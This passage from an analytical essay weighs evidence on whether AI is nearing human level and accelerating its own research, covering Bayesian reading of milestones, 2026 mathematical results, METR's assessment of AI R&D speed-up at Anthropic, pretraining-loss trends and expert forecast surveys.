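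The profile of ten scores is more useful than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and that other weights would be reasonable. Doubling the weight on storing memories, and reducing the others proportionally, would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 51%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would lower it to zero. A 30-point increase between two models therefore does not represent 30% of the progress needed to reach any particular level of ability.

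Some of the exclusions are also large. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten leave out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. Moravec would have expected machines to struggle most with several of those. Hendrycks and colleagues left them out because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body. That choice is defensible for a definition but not for a forecast about jobs.

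Human tests may not measure the same abilities in machines. Repeating a string of digits backwards is useful in a test for people because those who do it well tend to reason well too, but a simple program can do it perfectly without reasoning at all. The theory describes which abilities go together in people, and someone would have to show that they also go together in machines. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already described a related problem, which is that evaluators who test an ability instead of a task no longer have a clear definition of what the machine should do. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the choice of test partly to the grader, so two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

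### How far a milestone should move a belief

All these arguments bear on one quantity, which is how likely a machine would be to reach the milestone if human-level AI were *not* close. Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on it. For a forecast H and a milestone M,

P(H given M) = P(M given H) · P(H) / [P(M given H) · P(H) + P(M given not H) · P(not H)]

A person who gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years expects it in 20 of 100 possible futures. If a milestone is 95% likely when human-level AI is that close and 80% likely otherwise, it occurs in 19 of those 20 futures and in 64 of the other 80. Human-level AI arrives within five years in 19 of the 83 futures with the milestone, so seeing the milestone should raise the person's estimate from 20% to only about 23%.

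Another milestone might be 60% likely in the first case and 10% likely in the second. It occurs in 12 of the 20 futures and 8 of the 80, so belief should rise to 60%. This milestone was less likely to happen, but it is far better evidence because it rarely happens without human-level AI.

A forecaster learns more from an easy milestone when machines miss it than when they reach it. In the example, machines reach the milestone in 95% of futures with human-level AI and 80% of those without it. If they missed it, one future with human-level AI would remain for every 16 without it, and the forecaster's belief that human-level AI will arrive should fall from 20% to about 6%.

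In 1958, many researchers would have thought a champion chess machine unlikely without human-level AI. Deep Blue showed that chess at that level doesn't require it. Translation seems similar. Machines have matched ordinary professionals on many texts in major languages while remaining well short of people at other work, so a forecaster should give the translation milestone a high chance of occurring without human-level AI.

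The correlations that let one benchmark score predict others can also reduce how much evidence each new score adds. Suppose one milestone of the stronger kind has raised belief to 60%. A second milestone that was equally informative and independent would raise it to 90%. But if any model that reaches the first was bound to reach the second, the second adds nothing, and belief should stay at 60%. A long list of new records may therefore amount to only a little more evidence than the first few.

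### Great theorems and simple games

The mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest test so far for both views. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This decades-old conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a collection of loops that uses each link exactly twice. In September, OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

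These results go far beyond the mathematics a well-educated adult can do, but they would add nothing to the AGI score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had the full 10% allotted to mathematics.

In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled a famous conjecture, scored 7.8% on games that members of the public could play. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score scandalous. For a few weeks it was strong evidence for sceptics, because it looked like Moravec's paradox in a single model. OpenAI replied that the test's software had been discarding the model's reasoning, and that keeping it roughly tripled the score. With its reasoning kept, the model also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Even the tripled score was below 25%, so the software alone did not explain the failure.

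Then GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark in September. The gap closed within two months, which is evidence against the view that it marked a boundary between calculation and general intelligence. Faisal reports that ARC Prize now sees the same abilities, including planning, memory and exploration, behind both the proofs and the games. That favours the view that skill at one task tends to come with skill at others. The speed of the change also makes the first-step fallacy seem less applicable to AI in general than it did when Dreyfus wrote.

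But a computer can check a formal proof, and a game shows when a player has won, whereas most work has no such clear test of success. According to Faisal, ARC Prize itself says that AI can work exhaustively through open problems *once someone has formalised them*. The models of autumn 2026 still fell short on Epoch AI's staff work and on METR's evaluation-design test, where choosing the question was a large part of the job. ARC Prize plans to focus its next test, ARC-AGI-4, on the invention of new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027.

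How much the proofs should change a forecast depends on how surprising they would have been if human-level AI were not close. A forecaster might again start with a 20% chance of human-level AI within five years, and think the proofs were 90% likely if it is that close. Someone who thinks training and massive search can solve checkable problems might put the chance of the proofs otherwise at 50%, and should end at 31%. Someone who believed that only a general reasoner could prove the Riemann hypothesis might have said 5%, and should end at 82%. The same generation of models fails at ordinary office work, which makes 5% hard to defend. But very few people wrote down either number before the proofs appeared, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a result was never surprising.

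## Studies of AI research: is AI accelerating its own progress?

A singularity of the kind Good imagined requires AI to repeatedly improve the research that produces AI, faster than that research gets harder. A proof of a famous theorem, a translation score or a time horizon is only indirect evidence of this, because it shows what a model can do, not how much the model helps to build its successor. In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on their own research, which come closest to measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development.

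### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback into three stages:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour, such as writing code or analysing results.
2. More labour raises the total research effort. Effort also includes the computing power for experiments, so extra labour adds little if every experiment has to wait for chips.
3. More effort produces more capable AI, and the loop starts again.

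The loop can weaken at any stage. Suppose agents triple the programming and analysis a team can do. Without more chips, the team's total effort might rise by only half. If the team has already made the easiest discoveries, that effort might produce only a slightly better model, which would add even less labour in the next round.

### When does the loop speed up?

The condition is easiest to see in an extreme case where AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on the problem) doubles once.

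One doubling of capability then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is now twice as capable. If it also gets through twice as much research in a month, the time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last. The AI works at twice the speed, so the doubling takes 11% less time. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 35% more time. The dividing line is r = 1. Small differences in r matter a great deal after a few rounds, as this table shows for a first doubling that takes six months:

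| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 7.2 years | 27 years |

At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years. No real program can improve without limit on the same chips, so r would have to fall at some point, and the important question is how far AI would get first. At r = 0.7, AI still does all the work of improving itself and never stops getting better, but there is no explosion, so self-improvement alone is not enough for a singularity.

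Neither assumption in this calculation holds yet, because people still direct the research and companies keep buying chips. The evidence from 2026 is about AI research that is only partly automated.

### How much labour AI adds

Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines of code, not their quality. The company says it does not reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code.

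In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) still used the figure to argue that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed.

In a simple version of such a model, the estimated gain depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose coding takes up a third of a researcher's time before and after agents arrive, and the other two-thirds produces as much as before. If extra code has the usual diminishing returns, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If half of the new lines are padding, the multiplier is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. If coding takes only a quarter of the time, eight times as much code multiplies output by the fourth root of 8, or about 1.7. A large gain seems likely, but the factor of two is uncertain.

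OpenAI measured its agents' labour by how long they ran. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation together ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time, which is an input, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research *output* for each human day. The organisation would have about four times its former labour if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but only 31% more if it were worth a tenth as much.

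Two less dramatic observations are better evidence that the agents help. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main internal channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the requests had moved. One team also stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Researchers who got bad answers from agents would presumably have gone back to asking colleagues.

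OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every category had grown since January, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the output. The company concluded that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which Kahn describes as a system that can set its own research questions.

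### METR's study of Anthropic

Extra labour matters to the loop only if it produces better models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's investigation of whether this was happening at Anthropic. The investigation ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

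Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Reasonable alternatives to METR's analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged the new rate to be "around twice" the old one, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

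Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no change in pace before or after it. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

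ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. METR's claim covered only well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far the scores reflect ability at real work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which could hide some of the recent growth.

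#### The share that AI gets credit for

A faster rise in scores is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the lower estimate of 1.4 is right, AI would account for about 0.3 of the extra 0.4.

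METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of late 2025, and thought other factors had probably influenced it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible reason, but readers have only a published trend in scores and METR's word for what caused it. METR disclosed that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, and that one of its team had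 declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

#### Almost two

The size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold, called "dramatic acceleration", when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

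In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement implied more precision than the data could support.

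### A jump, a steeper slope or a compounding one

If METR is right that progress doubled in speed, at least three different futures could follow. The numbers in this table are invented, and show how many points a company's best model gains on a capability index each year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| One-off change of pace | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
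| Compounding acceleration | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

At the end of the second year, the three are identical. Only compounding acceleration resembles an intelligence explosion, and a single measured doubling in pace cannot show that acceleration is compounding. According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", and that conclusion depends almost entirely on the condition.

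dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph to test a mixture. The points fitted quite well with a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure, because the jump accounts for part of the gain.

A more serious objection is that the change of pace may have little to do with AI doing research. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that now includes comments on METR's assessment, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped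 up by about the same amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was the same improvement arriving later. If so, each company has sped up once, and the two doublings do not combine into a fourfold speed-up in the best models from any company.

Epoch AI linked the earlier acceleration to several changes that came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power when models answer. It found the acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress there may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work. A better training method can therefore speed up progress on the tasks it suits without AI speeding up AI research.

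I find no way to reject nostalgebraist's account on the public scores alone.

METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the break in late 2025, and its case that AI now causes most of the acceleration depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. But Anthropic had offered a reasoning model since February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the large gains from reinforcement learning came well after the technique itself. If the pace doubled again without another new training method to explain it, that would be much stronger evidence of compounding.

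### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Because benchmarks saturate, OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026, based on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 80% gives 0.22. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average loss per token over a text, and a lower figure means better predictions.

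OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then at a rate of 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17% a year in the second. At these rates, the loss fell more in six months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

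The early line was nearly flat for reasons that make the contrast look larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also notes that the set of test code was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can shift the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way loss was measured produced the shape of the graph, but Mowshowitz doubted it.

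The bend may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once the company solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of saved-up research and unused computing power within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the company's model at that time as two years of research coming together. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one.

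*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. This fits gw's account rather well, because if the burst is still to come, AI was probably not the main cause of the fall in loss in 2026. The loss should soon fall more slowly if the cause was a backlog, which will run out, but should keep falling fast if AI's contribution is growing.

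Loss is also only a rough guide to a finished model's capabilities. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve and made the same point about what loss leaves out.

The mismatch was reversed in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the Epoch index and another capability index did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model can get much better at predicting one token without improving as much at using thousands of tokens to solve a problem. Until the improvement shows up in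 finished models, the loss data are evidence of faster progress at one stage of training, but only weak evidence about whether AI is accelerating its own progress.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind described its own progress differently when it released Gemini 4 Argon and the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the laboratory found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

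About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures independence more than speed, because a change that an agent writes in ten minutes after one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that a person mostly wrote. Anthropic's researchers also direct their agents, yet METR estimated that the pace of progress there had nearly doubled. The steady index is better evidence against a general acceleration than the 88% figure.

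On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than doing all of that work itself. The article also links this help to faster releases, but a company can release smaller updates more often without improving its models any faster.

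The two statements conflict less than they seem to. If each year's progress takes 30% more research than the last, and AI adds that 30%, the capability index rises in a straight line. AI is then a major factor, because progress would slow without it, but its gains only offset the growing difficulty of the work, so progress doesn't speed up. Google's newest models may also have changed things between October and late November, or AI's role may have been described more generously in an interview about product launches than in a safety report.

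### Can labour outrun computing power?

Some economists expect computing power to limit how much AI can accelerate its own progress. On the strictest version of this view, research needs labour and chips in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra chips. Davidson thinks the Anthropic result rules this out. Progress sped up to about twice its old pace when the supply of research labour grew much faster, even though computing power grew no faster than before. The argument is sound if METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause. If nostalgebraist is right, a better training method caused most of the speed-up, and the strict view could still be correct.

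A milder bottleneck could still stop progress from accelerating. In the fully automated case with r = 1.2, each doubling of capability needs 1.78 times as much research as the last. Progress accelerates if the more capable AI doubles the rate of research. But if it has to share the same chips and the rate rises by only 62%, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last (1.78 divided by 1.62), so progress slows even though r is the same.

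OpenAI's records offer slight evidence that chips are scarce. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of security concerns. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if they had more ideas than chips, although these may have been less valuable. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had grown considerably since 2025, so agents cannot account for the whole increase.

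Davidson also raises the possibility that many algorithmic improvements work only in larger training runs. If so, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would run out of improvements to find, however many AI researchers it had. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, and a limit that tightens gradually might not stop progress within a year.

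Because of these doubts, Davidson drew two different conclusions from METR's study. He now expects AI to take over AI research considerably sooner, because it is already better at the work and improving faster than he had thought. He became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, and wrote that it "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which he thinks would be more than society can handle.

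## Surveys and forecasts: what experts infer from milestones

Davidson's forecast is one researcher's interpretation of the evidence. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has collected thousands of forecasts through the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which AI researchers estimate the dates of individual milestones and of human-level AI. The gap between the two sets of dates shows how closely the researchers thought the milestones and human-level AI were connected.

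### How the survey produces a date

Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers the first, in which 352 of 1,634 invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences responded. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) kept almost all the questions and drew on the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which received 2,778 responses from authors published in six venues. Each person saw only some of the questions, so 1,714 people estimated a date for human-level AI and about 250 estimated a date for each milestone.

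The survey's version of human-level AI is "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when this will be feasible, not when employers will adopt it.

Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves. Suppose four people put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 95%, 60%, 30% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the published date is 2040, although none of the four put the chance at 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

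These are the years by which the average probability reached 50%:

| Survey | Machines beat people at every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, which used different wording and produced a date of 2060. The survey also included some of the 2016 respondents. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

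### The translation questions

The 2016 survey had three milestones on translation. The dates below add the median number of years to 2016.

- **An untrained bilingual.** The machine translates "about as good as a human who is fluent in both languages" but has no skill as a translator. It must manage this for most kinds of text and most popular languages, including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. (42 answers, 2024)
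- **Films with subtitles.** The machine translates speech in a language new to it, having learned that language only from an unlimited supply of subtitled films. It may use ordinary training data for other languages. (38 answers, 2026)
- **A Rosetta stone.** The machine translates a text from a newly discovered, difficult language into English "as well as a team of human experts". Its only guide is a single document that exists in both languages. (35 answers, 2033)

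In their abstract, Grace and colleagues summarised the translation forecast as AI outperforming humans at translating languages by 2024, and a chart caption described all the milestones as expert or professional performance. But the survey question asked only about amateur-level translation. The best-known forecast about machine translation therefore set a much lower bar than the company Translated did when it extrapolated towards parity with professionals.

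### Milestones now, automation much later

In 2016, researchers expected machines to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years, but expected the automation of all occupations to take 122 years. The 2023 answers showed a similar gap. Respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, including building a payment website from scratch and faking a new song by a famous artist. They dated the automation of every occupation to 2116, about eight decades after the end of that ten-year period.

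People who give those answers may see the milestones as necessary steps toward the end of human work, but not as signs that it is near. If they expected human jobs to last another eighty years after a milestone, and the milestone arrives on schedule, they have no reason to change their forecast for when those jobs will end.

The researchers responded to conspicuous progress. Their forecast date for human-level AI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the single year that brought ChatGPT and GPT-4. That year, their forecasts for the 32 tasks common to both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Respondents seem to have changed their long-run forecast for reasons other than the listed milestones.

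The American public draws a similar distinction between impressive feats and jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected the first and over half expected the second.

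### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In the survey table, the 2023 forecast date for machines doing every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task, and the gap was even wider in 2022. The two dates ought to agree, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation.

Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more remote. Some people may also have estimated when AI would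 be adopted, despite the instruction to estimate when it would be feasible.

A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, such as ten or fifty years, and their answers implied an average of 34 years. This effect and the previous one are both larger than the 13-year shift that made the 2023 survey famous.

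The shift is still informative because Grace and colleagues used the same wordings in both years. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the later forecast gave an earlier date than the combined 2022 figure. The survey is therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier forecasts among researchers than of human-level AI arriving in 2047 or any other particular year.

### What has happened to the milestones

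Few people have run the exact tests that the survey describes, so judging a milestone usually means finding the nearest published result.

| Milestone | Forecast (survey) | Nearest evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2024 (2016) | A machine beat the professional reference in 9 of 15 language pairs at WMT in 2025 | Probably, about on time |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 (2016) | Microsoft's and IBM's tests on telephone calls | Not shown |
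| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 (2016) | Researchers still dated it to the future in 2023 | Apparently late |
| Match a novice at a random computer game within ten minutes | 2028 (2016) | GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels in September 2026 | In part, early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023) | OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 | Yes, about 24 years early |

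The first translation item is the easiest of the three to judge. Among the survey's examples of hard languages, machines beat the professional at WMT in Czech and Chinese but not in Egyptian Arabic. The item only asks for the level of an untrained bilingual, which is a lower standard, so machines have very likely met it for the major languages. The failures in the Last Translation Benchmark are only weak evidence against this, since the item concerns most types of text rather than the hardest sentences. WMT's results don't show whether machines have met the other two items, which are about learning a new language from very little material.

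Researchers' forecast for the mathematics milestone was far too late. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers in the December 2024 round gave a median date of about 2054, later than the previous year's median. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem less than two years after that survey.

The survey also requires the machine to work "without more input from humans". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, so that proof may not count. The Navier–Stokes solution is a better candidate, although Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of his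 unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A strict judge could reject either case, but would find it much harder to reject all of the hundreds of other open problems that, by Todd's account, AI had solved by October.

Some respondents underestimated what AI could already do. A comment on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that in 2023 researchers predicted AI would manage simple Python programming in 2025, although it could probably do so already. If they misjudged existing capabilities by two years, their forecasts about 2047 are unlikely to be precise.

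The early results are good evidence that researchers underestimated progress on problems with checkable answers. They bear on a singularity only to the extent that such progress carries over to everything else, so the early misses don't show how much to correct the later dates. The mathematics milestone took three years instead of 27, which is nine times faster than forecast. The same survey's forecast for human-level AI was 24 years, and a ninefold correction would have put it in the summer of 2026. That correction applies the largest error on the list to a different question. Correcting by the laundry forecast would push human-level AI later.

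### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

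| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
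| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows.

He traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. In the logistic formula behind Epoch AI's index, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much extra capability as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%, so a model whose score has risen from 2% to 4% may soon start to gain points quickly.

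This scorecard is the best evidence against dismissing milestones as hype, because most forecasts based on trends in those milestones underestimated progress. If the milestones were hype, the forecasts should have overestimated it. The revenue figure strengthens this evidence because a company can train a model to do well on a benchmark but can't make customers pay for it in the same way. Todd also recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, a prediction the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

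The five rows count as less than five separate confirmations, though, because better models raise all of them together. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. At least one prominent forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was moving at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

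### Turning a trend into a date

The simplest way to get a date out of METR's time horizon is to choose a horizon that would count as success and work out how long the trend takes to reach it:

months needed = doubling time × log₂ (target horizon / present horizon)

A target of one working year (2,000 hours) is seven doublings away from the 16 hours reached in May 2026. AI would reach that target in September 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in the middle of 2029 if each takes five and a half. Raising the target to ten working years adds more than three doublings, or about 13 months at the faster pace.

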